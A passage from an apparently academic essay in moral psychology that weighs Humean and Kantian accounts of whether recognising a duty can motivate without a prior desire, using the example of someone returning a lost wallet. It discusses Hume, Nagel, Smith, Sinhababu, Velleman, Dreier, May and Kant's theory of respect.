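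One passage in the *Dissertation* seems to conflict with this, because it says that a calm passion moves the will "without exciting any sensible emotion". But Hume may be using "emotion" in its narrow sense of agitation. He was also used to positing feelings too slight to notice. Garrett points out that Hume claimed to have discovered an impression that "secretly attends every idea". Hume observed that very large or numerous things, such as an ocean or a fleet, move people noticeably, and concluded that this effect must be the sum of many small emotions, one for each part. The inference is shaky, since a whole can have effects that none of its parts has, but Hume did at least base it on a feeling people notice.

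Even if Hume believed that the student has a faint feeling, it may not be the feeling of a desire. Qu relies on the claim that calm passions feel much like beliefs, but if they do, a faint feeling is no better evidence of a passion than of a belief.

Qu answers that the two are hard but not impossible to tell apart. Hume says that the confusion affects people who lack a "strict philosophic eye". Following James Baillie, Qu compares the careful observer to a wine taster. In his essay on the standard of taste, Hume retells a story from *Don Quixote* in which two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen taste wine from a barrel and detect hints of leather and iron that everyone else had missed. Tasters can improve with practice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to 17th and 18th Century Theories of Emotions* notes that Hume treats taste as a calm state that people can cultivate. Perhaps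 people could also learn to notice their quieter desires.

The comparison leaves out the end of the story, when someone emptied the barrel and found at the bottom an old key with a leather thong tied to it. The key showed that the kinsmen had tasted something real and that the people who laughed at them were wrong. The student's case has no such independent check. Suppose one friend who is good at introspection says that in her place he notices a faint desire to study, while another, just as careful, says that he notices only the thought that he should. Hume can't treat noticing the desire as proof of better introspection unless he already knows that the desire is there.

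Hume may also be unable to allow this kind of mistake, because he holds that people can't be wrong about how their own perceptions appear to them. Qu replies that this covers only what a perception is like, not how someone classifies it afterwards. That seems fair, since a person can hear a note correctly and call it by the wrong name. The reply explains how the student could be wrong, but gives no reason to think that she is.

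### Is Hume's theory simpler?

Qu accepts, for the sake of argument, that many people in the student's position would say that a belief moved them. His main defence of Hume is that a good enough general theory can survive some awkward cases. He compares two hypotheses, where *Mx* means that *x* sets the end of an action, *Px* that *x* is a passion, and *Rx* that *x* is reason:

- Hume: ∀x (Mx → Px). Whatever sets an end is a passion.
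- The rationalist: ∀x (Mx → (Px ∨ Rx)). Whatever sets an end is either a passion or reason.

Hume's hypothesis is simpler because it needs only passions to set ends. Rationalists agree that passions often set ends, since people eat because they are hungry, but they add a faculty of practical reason that can set ends too. Qu thinks they leave this faculty mysterious. The example of hunger rules out the equally simple hypothesis that reason sets every end.

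Qu also appeals to one of Hume's rules for judging causes and effects, that the same effect never arises except from the same cause. Matches and lightning both start fires, which seems to contradict the rule, but Qu suggests that Hume means the deepest cause, which in both cases is heat together with something that can burn. By this rule, if setting an end is a single kind of effect, it should have a single kind of cause.

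Once a theory has this much support, Hume can use it to reinterpret the cases that don't fit. Qu compares this to Hume's treatment of the "monkish virtues", such as humility. Many people counted these as virtues, but Hume had concluded that virtues are qualities useful or agreeable to their owner or to others, so he reclassified them as vices. He treats the student's report in a similar way. Qu claims only that this approach is reasonable, and he is right that it makes the calm passion more than a desperate invention.

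Rationalists still have several replies. One is that the two hypotheses, as written, don't conflict, because if every end-setter is a passion, then every end-setter is either a passion or reason. Their actual claim is that reason *sometimes* sets an end. Simplicity is a good reason not to add that claim unless it is needed, but they cite the student as a case that needs it.

They can also question whether their account needs an extra faculty. Hume already allows a belief about pleasure to produce a desire through an original instinct. If a belief about duty can do the same, this adds a causal link, but not obviously a new faculty. The link is also no more mysterious than the instinct, which Hume doesn't explain either.

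The rule about causes is open to a similar reply. Reid observes that a man may eat because he is hungry, because he likes the taste, or for his health when he has no appetite. He concludes that a cause can be sufficient to produce an action without being the one that produced it. Hume would look for a single deeper cause behind all three. But he has to find that cause, and the rule doesn't show that it will be a passion.

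The rationalists' best precedent is Hume's own rejection of the theory that all motives are selfish. Some philosophers of his time held this theory, which is simpler than his. They explained away kindness by finding hidden self-interest behind it, much as he explains away reason by finding hidden passions. In response, Hume called the love of simplicity "the source of much false reasoning in philosophy". Qu mentions this precedent but thinks the cases differ because the counterexamples to Hume's theory are fewer and less clear. Perhaps they are, but they won't seem rare to people who often do what they think they should without detecting any desire to.

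Qu also says that simplicity becomes relevant only after Hume's arguments have made a case for his theory. If those arguments fail because Hume's list of the kinds of reasoning is incomplete, the case for the theory has to rely on simplicity more than Qu wants it to.

Suppose, though, that Hume is right that reason alone moves nobody. Then something else helps to keep the student at her desk, and she is in a motivational state that reason alone didn't produce. His argument supports calling her concern a feeling only in that thin sense. It doesn't show that she felt anything. Hume thought she would have a faint feeling, but he inferred this from his view that passions are impressions, and her own report counts against it. Nor does the argument show that she is disposed to feel anything, although she probably is. She would panic if she lost her notes the night before the test, but a rationalist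 would expect that too.

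## Does acting on a reason need a desire, and is a desire a feeling?

If the student revises on purpose, she must want something, at least in the sense of "want" that most philosophers now use. That doesn't settle where her desire came from or whether she has to be able to feel it. Hume thought that reason alone can't create a desire, and that people feel their desires, if only faintly. Some of his modern followers have dropped one or both of these claims and are still called Humeans.

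### Desires that come from reasons

According to the Humean theory of motivation, an action needs both a desire and a belief. The desire sets an end and the belief supplies a way of reaching it. A thirsty man puts a coin in a drinks machine because he wants a drink and believes the machine will give him one. On this view, the finder's belief about what she ought to do needed a desire to go with it, such as the desire to do what is right.

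Thomas Nagel, in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), accepts that people who act on purpose have a desire to do what they do. But he argues that this does not support Hume's view, because some desires are "motivated". May's use of "motivated" goes back to Nagel.

When a consideration moves people to act, we can always say that they wanted to act, because this is how we describe anyone who pursues a goal. But Nagel points out that the desire may exist only because the consideration moved them, in which case it can't explain why they were moved. His main example is prudence. Someone who will be in Italy in six weeks has a reason to start learning Italian now, because he will have a reason to speak it when he gets there. A Humean has to add a present desire, perhaps a desire to satisfy future desires. Nagel thinks the future reason is enough, and that seeing it makes the man want to learn.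 He treats altruism similarly, with other people in place of the future self. The finder sees that the owner has a reason to want his wallet back, and takes this as a reason for her too.

Nagel is right that finding a desire behind every action does not prove Hume right, since both sides expect to find one. But it does not prove Nagel right either, because a Humean can grant that recognising a reason could produce a desire without an earlier desire, and still doubt that this ever happens.

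Nagel also argues that Humeans rely on reason even to explain the use of a drinks machine. Thirst could conceivably make a man want to put a coin in his pencil sharpener, but we would consider that a strange compulsion. Nagel thinks wanting to put the coin in the machine is different because the man sees that this will get him a drink, and reason extends his motivation from the end to the means. Finlay (2023), in *Motivation to the Means*, replies that the desire for the end is enough. On his analysis, desiring something is engaging in mental activity aimed at bringing it about, so a man who wants a drink and knows about the machine is already motivated to use it. This is a good answer about means, but it doesn't explain how people come to want their ends, which is what matters in the wallet case.

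### Desire as a disposition

Michael Smith (1987), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation*, gave what became the standard modern argument that action needs a desire:

1. To have a motivating reason is, among other things, to have a goal.
2. To have a goal is to be in a state that the world must fit.
3. A state that the world must fit is a desire.

Bricke borrowed this idea, called direction of fit, for his reading of Hume. Smith makes it more exact by asking what happens to a belief or desire that something be so when the person perceives that it is not. When the finder sees the wallet on the train seat, a belief that it is in its owner's pocket tends to disappear, while a desire for it to be in his pocket tends to survive and dispose her to get it there. For Smith, a desire is a set of such dispositions to act in various ways given various beliefs.

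This account does not mention feeling. Smith thinks that people can be wrong about what they want, which would be odd if a desire were a sensation like an itch. He imagines a man who goes out of his way each morning to buy his newspaper at a stand with mirrors behind the counter, although he could buy the same paper on his direct route to work. If you suggested that he goes there to look at himself, he would sincerely deny it. But if the owner took the mirrors down, he would no longer prefer the stand. He has a desire to see his reflection, even if introspection does not reveal it.

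On this view, the finder counts as having wanted to return the wallet because she would have taken another street if hers had been closed, and would have turned back if she had learned that the owner had thrown the wallet away. It doesn't matter that she reports feeling nothing in particular. Piper objects, in *The Belief-Desire Model of Motivation*, that if performing an action makes it true by definition that a person desired its end, she may examine her motives carefully and find no sign of the desire. The example of the newspaper buyer partly answers Piper, because taking down the mirrors gives us evidence of his desire that doesn't depend on introspection. We have such evidence about the finder too, but it shows only that she had the goal of returning the wallet. A rationalist can say that she had this goal because of what she believed.

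Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, says that when someone helps a person in need, her desire to help and her belief that she can help cause the action from the background. The need is in the foreground, because she thinks about it when she decides. The finder was thinking about the name on the card, not about herself and her desires, so her failure to notice a desire is weak evidence that she didn't have one. That failure is also compatible with her having had no desire until she thought about the card.

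The idea of fit is hard to make precise. Some football fans stop wanting their team to win as soon as they see it losing, and some people go on believing that a loved one is honest despite the evidence. Smith can reply that he is describing only how beliefs and desires *tend* to behave. A more serious worry is that one state might have both directions of fit. PhilPapers' *Desire and Motivation* describes philosophers who believe in such states, called "besires". The finder's thought that she ought to return the wallet could be one, because it would disappear if she found out that the wallet was her own, and it would also lead her to go to the owner's house.

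Depression is good evidence against besires. A severely depressed man may still think that he ought to visit his mother, with the same confidence and for the same reasons, yet have no inclination to go. If the thought and the motivation were one state, he couldn't lose one and keep the other. The example doesn't count against Nagel's view, because a belief that normally produces a desire may fail to do so when someone is ill.

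Smith has also come to give affect a place in desire. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem* he mentions "the affective and motivational dispositions constitutive of intrinsic desire", meaning desire for something in itself. People who want their friends to do well are disposed to be pleased when they imagine it, as well as to help bring it about. Smith thinks that coherence requires the two dispositions to go together. Someone who delights in the thought of her friend's success but would do nothing to help is open to criticism, and presumably so is someone who works for it but is never pleased by the thought. On this view, the finder should be disposed to feel something about the wallet reaching its owner, even if she felt nothing on the train. Christoph Fehige goes further in a chapter of Millgram's *Varieties of Practical Reasoning* (2001), holding that caring about something consists in pleasant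 and unpleasant thoughts about it.

### Desire as a source of feeling

In *The Humean Theory of Motivation Reformulated and Defended*, Neil Sinhababu (2009) thinks a Humean should say much more about what desires do. His version avoids the triviality that Qu finds in definitional accounts of desire, because he defends it as a claim about human beings that could be false. He doesn't think it holds of every possible agent.

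Besides moving people to act, he argues, desires do the following:

- **They cause pleasure and displeasure.** People feel good when something they want becomes more likely, or when they picture it vividly, and bad when it becomes less likely.
- **They direct attention.** A hungry person who walks into a kitchen looks at the pie and not at the grain of the table.
- **They respond to vivid images.** Seeing or imagining the thing strengthens the desire's other effects, most of all the feelings.

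Desires also come in two kinds, positive desires and aversions. People are delighted when they can get what they want and disappointed when they can't. With an aversion, they are relieved to avoid its object and anxious when it threatens. Sinhababu uses this difference to explain why duty feels different from wanting a good meal. His *Précis of Humean Nature* (2018) describes a person who takes promises seriously and finds that she may have to break one. She becomes anxious, keeps thinking about the person she promised, and looks for a way out, and she is relieved if she finds one. Kant and others thought that such a motive was something other than desire, but to Sinhababu it looks like an ordinary aversion, of the same kind as a fear of spiders.

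How strongly people should feel something depends, on his account, on how much they want it and how far its likelihood changes. We could write this roughly as

pleasure ≈ *s* × Δ*p*

where *s* is the strength of the desire and Δ*p* is the change in how likely the person thinks she is to get what she wants. Give the finder's desire a strength of 6, and suppose that she is 95% sure the wallet will reach its owner. As she walks, she becomes 97% sure. The formula gives 6 × 0.02, or 0.12, which is next to nothing. Then she realises that she has left the wallet on a bus, and her confidence falls to 20%. Now the formula gives 6 × −0.77, or about −4.6, and she should feel awful. The numbers are invented, but they show how someone can have a fairly strong desire and feel nothing while things go to plan. Sinhababu gives the example of getting dressed in the morning. His aversion to being naked in public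 makes him put on his clothes without any feeling, and it makes him uncomfortable when he vividly imagines being out without them.

This explains the finder's calm better than Hume does, because it doesn't require her to have had a faint feeling that she failed to notice. It can also be tested. If she was tempted for a moment to keep the money, so that returning the wallet briefly looked less likely, she should have felt a twinge of discomfort. People who hesitate before doing the right thing should on the whole feel more than people who never consider doing anything else. People who reliably returned wallets, but were never displeased to fail or relieved to succeed, would be counterexamples to Sinhababu's view.

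He also has evidence that motivation depends on more than belief. He retells Hume's story of Themistocles, who had a secret plan to burn the other Greek states' ships in a nearby port. The Athenians let only Aristides hear the plan, and he reported that it would greatly benefit Athens but was terribly unjust. They rejected it unanimously. Hume thought this showed how little the bare word "advantage" stirs the imagination, whereas a historian had taken it as proof of the Athenians' intense love of justice. Hume thought they might have voted differently if someone had described the burning fleets to them. The finder might likewise walk faster if the wallet had a photograph in it, even if she was no more certain that she ought to return it.

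Much of this evidence comes from comparing moral concern with obvious desires. In *Virtue, Desire, and Silencing Reasons*, Sinhababu (2016) answers John McDowell, who thinks that a kind person perceives what a situation requires and that this involves nothing like hunger. Sinhababu compares a hungry person looking at strawberries with a kind person looking at a pedestrian with a broken leg. The hungry person grows impatient in a slow queue, as the kind person does when her phone takes a long time to start. Neither pays attention to birds singing nearby. Seeing ripe fruit affects the hungry person more than seeing a closed packet, and hearing the man moan affects the kind person more than watching him through a soundproof window. Since McDowell needs desire to explain hunger anyway, Sinhababu thinks that McDowell shouldn't add a special perceptual capacity to explain kindness.

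The comparison with hunger works well for kindness, but the finder felt no pity. Sinhababu says that honest people notice when something they are about to say would be a lie, and find lying unpleasant even when they have no choice. The finder's honesty could work the same way, by making her notice that the wallet had an owner. But she noticed little else, and the comparison is weaker for a person who reports hardly any of the effects such a desire should have.

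Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare mention that the psychologist Kent Berridge and others found that wanting something and liking it can occur separately. For example, an addict may crave a drug he no longer enjoys. This isn't quite a counterexample to Sinhababu's view, because he ties desire to pleasure at the *prospect* of getting something, and an addict may be delighted to find a dealer. The finding does suggest that the link between motivation and pleasure is a fact about how human brains usually work. Sinhababu can accept that, since his claims are only about human beings.

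### A desire to act on reasons

Suppose the finder did have a desire to do whatever she had reason to do. David Velleman thinks that everyone who acts has such a desire, and that without it people wouldn't be agents. In *What Happens When Someone Acts?* (1992), he argues that the usual story, in which a desire and a belief cause someone's behaviour, leaves out the person. His problem, as quoted in *Agency and Alienation*, is "finding an agent at work amid the workings of the mind". He imagines meeting an old friend to settle a minor difference. His friend's offhand remarks provoke him, he answers more and more sharply, and they part in anger. Later he realises that his grievances had built up over several weeks into a resolution to end the friendship, and that this resolution made his words sharp. His own desires and beliefs caused what he said, but it seems to him that the resolution produced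 his words without his taking part.

Velleman thinks the missing element is the role agents play when they review their motives and side with some of them. No ordinary motive can play this role, because the agent can step back from it and review it. The desire to act in accordance with reasons can play it, because someone who steps back from that desire and asks whether to go along with it is looking for a reason, and so is still acting on the desire. When the finder considers both the money and the owner, and sees that she has better reason to return the wallet, this desire strengthens her motive to return it. She need not notice the desire, since it directs her thinking, and Velleman doesn't require her to feel it.

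Velleman (1996), in *Possibility of Practical Reason*, applies this approach to an old argument about what can be a reason. Many philosophers hold that a consideration gives someone a reason only if it appeals to an inclination the person already has, which seems to make reasons depend on individual taste. But if all agents share an inclination just because they are agents, reasons can appeal to that one. Reasons would then depend on inclination, as Humeans hold, but not on individual taste, which is closer to Kant's view.

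*Agency and Alienation* rejects the search for an agent among the parts of a mind and says we should look instead at the agent's place in the world. Velleman's theory also has trouble with people who knowingly do what they think they have less reason to do. *Agency and Normative Self-Governance* discusses this clear-eyed weakness of will as an objection to theories on which practical reasoning must aim at a justification. Velleman can say that a weak-willed smoker does want to act on his reasons but has a stronger craving. But then the desire to act on reasons looks like one more motive competing with the craving, and it is hard to see why that desire, rather than the craving, should count as the smoker himself.

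Velleman's desire also explains little about moral concern. A thief who carefully considers which of two wallets is safer to take acts on reasons too. To explain why the finder returned the wallet, we need to add that she counted the owner's claim as a reason, which the desire doesn't make her do.

### Dreier's regress

*Humean Doubts about Categorical Imperatives*, James Dreier's chapter in Millgram's collection, raises a difficulty for the idea that people are always moved to act on reasons by a further desire. Imagine a man who wants to catch the 8.15 train and knows that he will miss it unless he leaves now. He has nothing he would rather do, but he doesn't get up, because he has no tendency to be motivated by the thought that something is a means to what he wants. Could we cure him by giving him the desire he seems to be missing?

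1. He wants to catch the train and believes that leaving now is the only way to do it. This doesn't motivate him to leave.
2. We give him a desire to take the means to his ends.
3. Leaving now is a way to satisfy this new desire, and he knows it.
4. But knowing that something is a way to get what he wants doesn't motivate him. He stays where he is.
5. If we give him a desire to satisfy the desire we have just given him, the same thing happens again.

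Lewis Carroll told a similar story about logic. A tortoise accepts two premises but refuses to draw the conclusion that follows from them. Achilles gets it to accept a further premise, that if the first two are true then the conclusion is true, but the tortoise still won't draw the conclusion. However many premises it accepts, it still has to infer the conclusion from them.

Dreier is broadly sympathetic to Hume, but he concludes that the rule of taking the means to one's ends can't get its authority from a desire to follow it. The rule applies to anyone with ends, whatever else they want. This limits what Velleman's desire to act on reasons can do. If that desire works by combining with the finder's belief that she has reason to return the wallet, it can work only if she already responds to means and ends. So it can't be what makes her responsive to reasons in the first place. At some point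 she must simply be disposed to go from seeing a reason to acting on it.

A rationalist might argue that if people need no extra desire to get from an end and a means to an action, perhaps they also need none to get from "I ought to return this" to returning it. But the man in the chair starts with a desire to catch the train, and a Humean will say that his motivation to leave comes from that desire. The thought "I ought to return this" may contain no desire. The regress also works against beliefs, because telling the man that he *ought* to take the means to his ends gives him another belief, and he can still fail to act on it.

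Finlay could deny that such a man could exist. If wanting something already includes being motivated towards the means, a man who isn't motivated at all by knowing how to catch the train doesn't want to catch it. This seems right about a man who never responds to any means, but less convincing about someone who fails to respond on one occasion, since people can want to get fit and still spend the evening on the sofa. Finlay might answer that they feel some pull to go out but a stronger one to stay in.

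### Can a moral belief create a desire?

Most of the positions so far allow that the finder wanted to return the wallet. May agrees, but thinks her moral belief could have produced the desire directly. An example from PhilPapers is someone who wants to give $200 to Oxfam because she believes she is morally obligated to. Sinhababu rejects May's view because, on his Humean theory, reasoning can create a new desire only if it starts from an old one. He also holds that desires and beliefs about means together produce all action.

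The second part allows some new desires that don't come from earlier ones. In a passage Velleman quotes, Stephen Darwall describes a person who smells an apple pie and wants a piece, without having wanted to eat anything beforehand. The person didn't reach this desire by reasoning, so Sinhababu can allow it. May needs a case in which somebody reasons their way to a desire without help from an earlier one.

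Sinhababu thinks that leaving out the second part gives up everything interesting in Hume. Smith, the best-known defender of the Humean theory, leaves it out. He holds that believing an act is right can produce a new desire to do it, because he thinks a rational person wants to do what she believes she has reason to do. On this point he agrees with Nagel and May. Sinhababu accuses Smith of "betraying Hume to the Kantians". This seems fair, since Hume would have rejected a theory on which beliefs about reasons can set people's ends.

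Three claims about moral judgement show why the disagreement matters:

- Moral judgements are beliefs.
- Moral judgements can produce motivation of their own.
- The Humean theory, with both of Sinhababu's parts, is true of human beings.

If all three are true, human beings never make moral judgements, because no state of a human mind could both be a belief and motivate on its own. Smith and May avoid this conclusion by denying the full Humean theory. Sinhababu denies that moral beliefs motivate on their own. He thinks the finder's belief moved her only if it combined with something like a desire not to do wrong. More often, he says, moral motivation comes from the same emotional dispositions that give people their moral beliefs. A disposition to feel guilty about stealing, for example, explains why someone both comes to see stealing as wrong and is averse to it.

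May relies partly on how people ordinarily explain their actions. In *Because I Believe It's the Right Thing to Do*, he argues that these explanations often cite a belief about what one ought to do without mentioning an earlier desire, and that Humeans need a good argument for revising them. He then argues that the main Humean arguments fail, including those from simplicity and from what desire feels like. In *Regard for Reason in the Moral Mind*, he turns to psychology. Batson's coin-flippers and the man who talks himself into keeping a lost $20 seem to need to believe they are acting rightly before they can go ahead.

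These cases are good evidence that moral beliefs affect what people do, but poor evidence about whether the beliefs need help from a desire. A Humean can say that the man with the $20 has always wanted not to do wrong, and that his excuse works by persuading him that keeping the money isn't wrong. Smith's *The Moral Problem* (1994) argues against this standing desire. When a good person becomes convinced that she should vote for a different party, her motivation changes with her belief. If this happened only because she wanted to do whatever is right, he argues, she would care about the people her vote affects only as a means to being moral, which he calls a fetish. The argument is stronger for kindness than for the finder, because she had no pity for the owner and what she cared about may well have been doing the right thing.

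Sinhababu's evidence comes from feelings. In Darwall's example, a woman called Roberta learns that other people are suffering, reacts with shock and dismay, and forms a desire to help, apparently from her beliefs alone. Sinhababu takes her shock and dismay as a sign that she was already averse to suffering, because people feel bad when they get vivid evidence of something they are averse to, whereas a belief alone wouldn't upset her. Rationalists could answer that moral beliefs can also cause displeasure and direct attention, but he says this would give beliefs all the properties of desires, and that his own theory is simpler.

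This is a strong objection to besires. It is much weaker against May, who can say that Roberta's belief produced a real desire, which then made her feel dismayed, kept her attention on the victims and led her to help. He only has to say that beliefs can cause desires, not that they have any other properties of desires. May's theory has one more kind of cause than Sinhababu's. But Sinhababu has to credit people with desires they had shown no sign of until the occasion arose, so his account of any one person isn't obviously simpler.

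Better evidence would come from people whose moral beliefs change through argument. Suppose the finder has always kept the extra money when a cashier gives her too much change, and has never minded. A friend convinces her that this is no different from keeping a lost wallet, and she starts to give the money back. May would say that the new belief gave her a new desire. Sinhababu would say that she already wanted not to do wrong and has learned something about what is wrong. If he is right, she should feel uncomfortable as soon as she sees her friend's point, and the more she cares about doing right in general, the more uncomfortable she should feel. If people with little general concern to do right changed their behaviour just as readily, May's explanation would be better.

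## How can respect for the moral law be a feeling produced by reason?

Kant thought recognising a duty can move people who had no earlier desire to do it, but he admitted he could not explain how. Students' notes from his ethics lectures in the 1770s record him saying that the understanding can judge an action to be good, but that giving this judgement the power to move the will is "the philosopher's stone", the substance alchemists hoped would turn base metal into gold. He added that nobody would ever see how it could happen. In *Kant on Moral Sensibility and Moral Motivation*, Ware (2014) reads Kant's later theory of respect as an answer to this puzzle, though one that approaches it differently.

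### Kant's first solution

In an essay he wrote in 1762, Kant left open whether cognition or feeling decides the first principles of morality, and he praised Hutcheson's work on moral feeling. By 1770 he had concluded that people grasp moral concepts through pure understanding. Walschots (2022), in *Achtung in Kant and Smith*, traces the puzzle of how reason can produce a feeling to a change in Kant's view of the mind at about this time. Kant gave up the doctrine, which he associated with Leibniz and Wolff, that thinking and sensing differ only in how distinct they are. He could then no longer treat moral thoughts and moral feelings as differing only in degree, so it became unclear how one could lead to the other.

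Kant's first solution was to train feeling separately, by having parents and teachers make children ashamed of wrong actions until their feelings matched their judgements. He thought punishment would teach children only that such actions have bad consequences, while shame would teach them that the actions themselves are bad. Walschots objects that the judgement then has little effect on action. Someone with well-trained feelings would return a wallet even without understanding why they should. This would not have troubled Hume, who thought custom can turn a regard for honesty into a settled motive, but Kant wanted the judgement itself to influence action.

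Kant's mature solution first appears in notes from his 1784 lectures on natural law, and then in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). What moves people to act morally is respect for the moral law, the principle that they should act only on policies they could will everyone to follow. Walschots argues that Kant found a model for this in Adam Smith's *Theory of Moral Sentiments*, which came out in German in 1770. Smith describes a man who is furious enough to kill an enemy over a slight provocation, but who holds back out of regard for a general rule against such revenge. The translator usually rendered "regard" as *Achtung*, Kant's word for respect, and turned the "sense of duty" into a *feeling* of duty. A German reader would therefore have found a single idea that combined recognizing a rule's authority with being moved to obey it. The similarity to Kant's view is striking,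 but he probably read the book in the early 1770s and went on teaching his first solution, so the book is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

### Cognition, feeling and desire

Kant's solution depends on his division of the mind into the faculties of cognition, desire and feeling, which Walschots (2024) sets out in *Kant and Hutcheson on the Psychology of Moral Motivation*. A cognition represents an object, as when the finder reads the name on the card. A desire is a representation that tends to make its object real. Her thought of the wallet back with its owner is a desire if it leads her to take it to him. A feeling concerns only the person who has it. Kant defines pleasure as the representation that an object or action agrees with the "subjective conditions of life", and by life he means a being's capacity to act on its desires. In Ware's example of someone who enjoys the taste of wine,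 the pleasure is an awareness that the wine suits the drinker. It adds nothing to what the drinker knows about the wine, but it may lead to a desire for another glass.

Hume classes both desires and feelings as impressions, whereas Kant separates them. For Kant, the finder's desire to return the wallet is not itself a feeling, even if a feeling produced it.

In the example of the wine, cognition leads to feeling, and feeling leads to desire. Walschots thinks Kant applies the same order to moral action, and he uses it to explain what Kant means by an "incentive". Kant defines an incentive as what subjectively determines the will of a being whose reason doesn't automatically follow the moral law. According to Walschots, Kant took the idea from Alexander Baumgarten, whose textbooks he taught from and who treats incentives as the "impelling causes" of desire. For Kant, incentives impel people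 but don't force them to act, since a person still has to choose. On this interpretation, recognising the law has to produce a feeling because people need a feeling to give them a desire, though some of Kant's readers deny that respect has this role.

Kant also distinguishes a higher and a lower form of each faculty. Wolff and Baumgarten had used "higher" and "lower" for clearer and less clear cognition, but Kant uses them for a difference in source. The lower forms come from the senses and imagination, and the higher forms come from the intellect, which includes reason.

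| Faculty | Lower form | Higher form |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cognition | Seeing that there is cash in the wallet | Recognising that one ought to return it |
| Feeling | Pleasure at the thought of spending the cash | Respect for the moral law |
| Desire | Wanting the cash | Wanting to return the wallet because it is right |

A Humean will accept the left-hand column and ask for evidence that anything belongs in the lower two boxes on the right. The classification allows for feelings and desires that come from reason, but it isn't evidence that any exist, so Kant has to show that elsewhere.

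### A feeling that people produce in themselves

Kant introduces respect as a feeling in a footnote to the *Groundwork*, where he expects readers to accuse him of taking refuge in an obscure feeling. He replies that respect is a feeling, but one that doesn't come from an outside influence, as the pleasure of a warm bath or the fear of a growling dog does. It is "self-wrought by a rational concept", arising from a person's own thought of a law that binds her. Respect is therefore the effect of the law on a person and not the cause of the law. This is his answer to Hutcheson, who, as Kant understood him, held that people tell right from wrong by a special feeling. For Kant, the finder feels respect because she already recognises that she ought to return the wallet.

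Kant compares respect to fear and to inclination, his word for habitual desire. Respect resembles fear because the law binds people whether or not it suits them. It resembles inclination because people impose the law on themselves through their own reason.

Ware thinks these comparisons leave a gap. He gives the example of a driver who would like to speed but slows down when he sees a police officer. The driver is annoyed, but his annoyance can't explain why he slowed down, because he felt it only after he had decided to avoid a fine. Respect could be like this. If the finder feels only annoyance at losing the money, the feeling comes too late to be a motive for returning it. Kant needs a feeling more closely connected to the thought that she ought to return the wallet.

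### What Kant thinks he can show

Late in the *Groundwork*, Kant says that human beings can will what reason prescribes only if reason can produce a feeling of pleasure in doing their duty. But he says nobody can comprehend how a thought that contains nothing sensible could produce a feeling. His reason is that people can know causes only within possible experience, where they can observe one event following another, and pure reason is not an event of that sort. In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), he says that how a law can directly determine the will is the same question as how free will is possible, and that human reason can't answer it. He promises to show only what the law "must effect" in the mind when it acts as an incentive.

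So Kant asks what someone who accepts the law has to feel, and doesn't try to explain how reason causes that feeling. Ware describes this as a change from an outside observer's point of view to that of the person acting. He also notes that the limit on knowledge applies to Kant's opponents, because anyone who says that reason can't produce a feeling is claiming to know something about causes that nobody can know.

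This is a good reply to someone who claims that such a feeling is impossible. It is less effective against Hume, who also held that nobody can tell by thinking alone what might cause what. Hume can say that when we look at how people come to act, we find passions at work, and that Kant has given no evidence of anything else. Kant answers that people are directly aware of the moral law as binding on them. He calls this awareness a "fact of reason" because they can't derive it from anything they knew before, and he thinks he has established it before he turns to respect. In explaining the feeling, he therefore assumes that the finder is under a law and knows it. A reader who doubts this will find no new argument for it in the discussion of respect.

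### Humiliation and esteem

In the *Critique*, Kant distinguishes two tendencies that the law opposes. Self-love is people's ordinary concern for their own wants, which Kant accepts within limits. Self-conceit is self-love that "makes itself lawgiving", so that people treat their wants as the final authority on what to do. The finder shows self-love if she would like to have the money, but she would show self-conceit if she thought that wanting it settled what to do.

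Kant thinks all human beings have this tendency, including modest ones. Ware explains it as a kind of illusion. The moon looks larger near the horizon, even to an astronomer who knows that it isn't. Similarly, people feel the pull of their desires constantly, and before any other demand, so their own happiness is prominent whenever they think about what to do, and they easily mistake that prominence for authority.

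Kant says that the law "infringes upon" self-love but "strikes down" self-conceit. Applied to the wallet, his account goes like this:

1. The finder asks whether she could will that everyone kept lost property when nobody was looking. She finds that she couldn't, and recognises that she ought to return the wallet whatever she would like to do with the money.
2. This frustrates her self-love. She would still like the money, so she feels some displeasure, of the same kind as the driver's.
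3. It also strikes down her self-conceit. She sees that wanting the money never gave her any right to it, and that she was wrong to let it count for so much. Kant calls this feeling humiliation.
4. The law that humbles her comes from her own reason, so she also becomes aware that she can act independently of what she wants. She feels this as esteem for the law and approval of herself as a rational being.
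5. She takes an interest in returning the wallet for its own sake, and sets off.

The interest in the last step is new. Kant distinguishes *taking an interest* in an action from *acting from* an interest in what the action will bring. A passenger who returns a wallet for a reward acts from an interest he already had. On Kant's account, the finder comes to care about returning the wallet because she recognises that she ought to.

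Kant treats the humiliation and the esteem as two sides of one feeling, and there are two ways to explain the connection. The first is mechanical. If self-conceit holds people back from following the law, then weakening it helps the law influence them, and Kant says that this makes respect a positive effect too, though an indirect one. This explains why humiliation might make someone more likely to act well, but not why it should be uplifting. Ware instead argues that the humiliation and the esteem have the same object, the person's power to decide which considerations have authority for her. She is humbled because she misused this power and uplifted because she has it. On his view the feeling no longer comes too late, because it is an awareness of the same freedom that she exercises in following the law.

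Ware's explanation works only if people regard the law as their own. Someone who hears his conscience as the voice of a strict father may feel humiliated but not uplifted. Kant would say that such a person misunderstands where the law comes from. If so, the esteem depends on accepting something close to Kant's theory of the law, and it's hard to claim that everyone who recognises a duty must feel that esteem.

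In Kant's own best example, a man has wronged someone he has good reason to dislike, and only he knows that he was at fault. Vanity, selfishness and dislike all make him reluctant to confess. He finds that he can set them aside, and this gives him a sense of independence that does him good. Many people will recognise this mixture of shame and relief.

The finder reports no such feeling. Ware considers the objection that people seldom remember being humiliated by the moral law, and replies that Kant is working out what any rational being with the capacity to feel must experience, not generalising from what people report. But this makes the finder's case harder for Kant, because if every such being must feel respect on recognising a duty, then she felt it, and her report is wrong or incomplete.

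Kant could say that the finder felt very little because there was little in her for the law to oppose. Kolomý (2022), in *Kant on Moral Feeling and Respect*, suggests that the painful side of respect probably grows stronger when people want to do what duty forbids, though Kant doesn't say so. With this addition, Kant, like Hume, relies on a feeling that the finder hardly noticed. His position is still somewhat better than Hume's, because he infers the feeling from a conflict between what she wanted and what she judged, and we can find out about both without first assuming that she felt anything. We can also check whether a finder who is behind with her rent feels the loss of the money, and the shame of having been tempted, much more keenly, as she should on his account.

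### Inclination, fear and sympathy

Kant distinguishes respect from familiar motives by where it comes from, what it is directed at, and whether people can lack it. Without these differences, respect could be just one of those motives under another name.

| Motive | Source | Object | Could a rational human being lack it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An inclination | Past experience of something agreeable | The agreeable thing | Yes, tastes differ |
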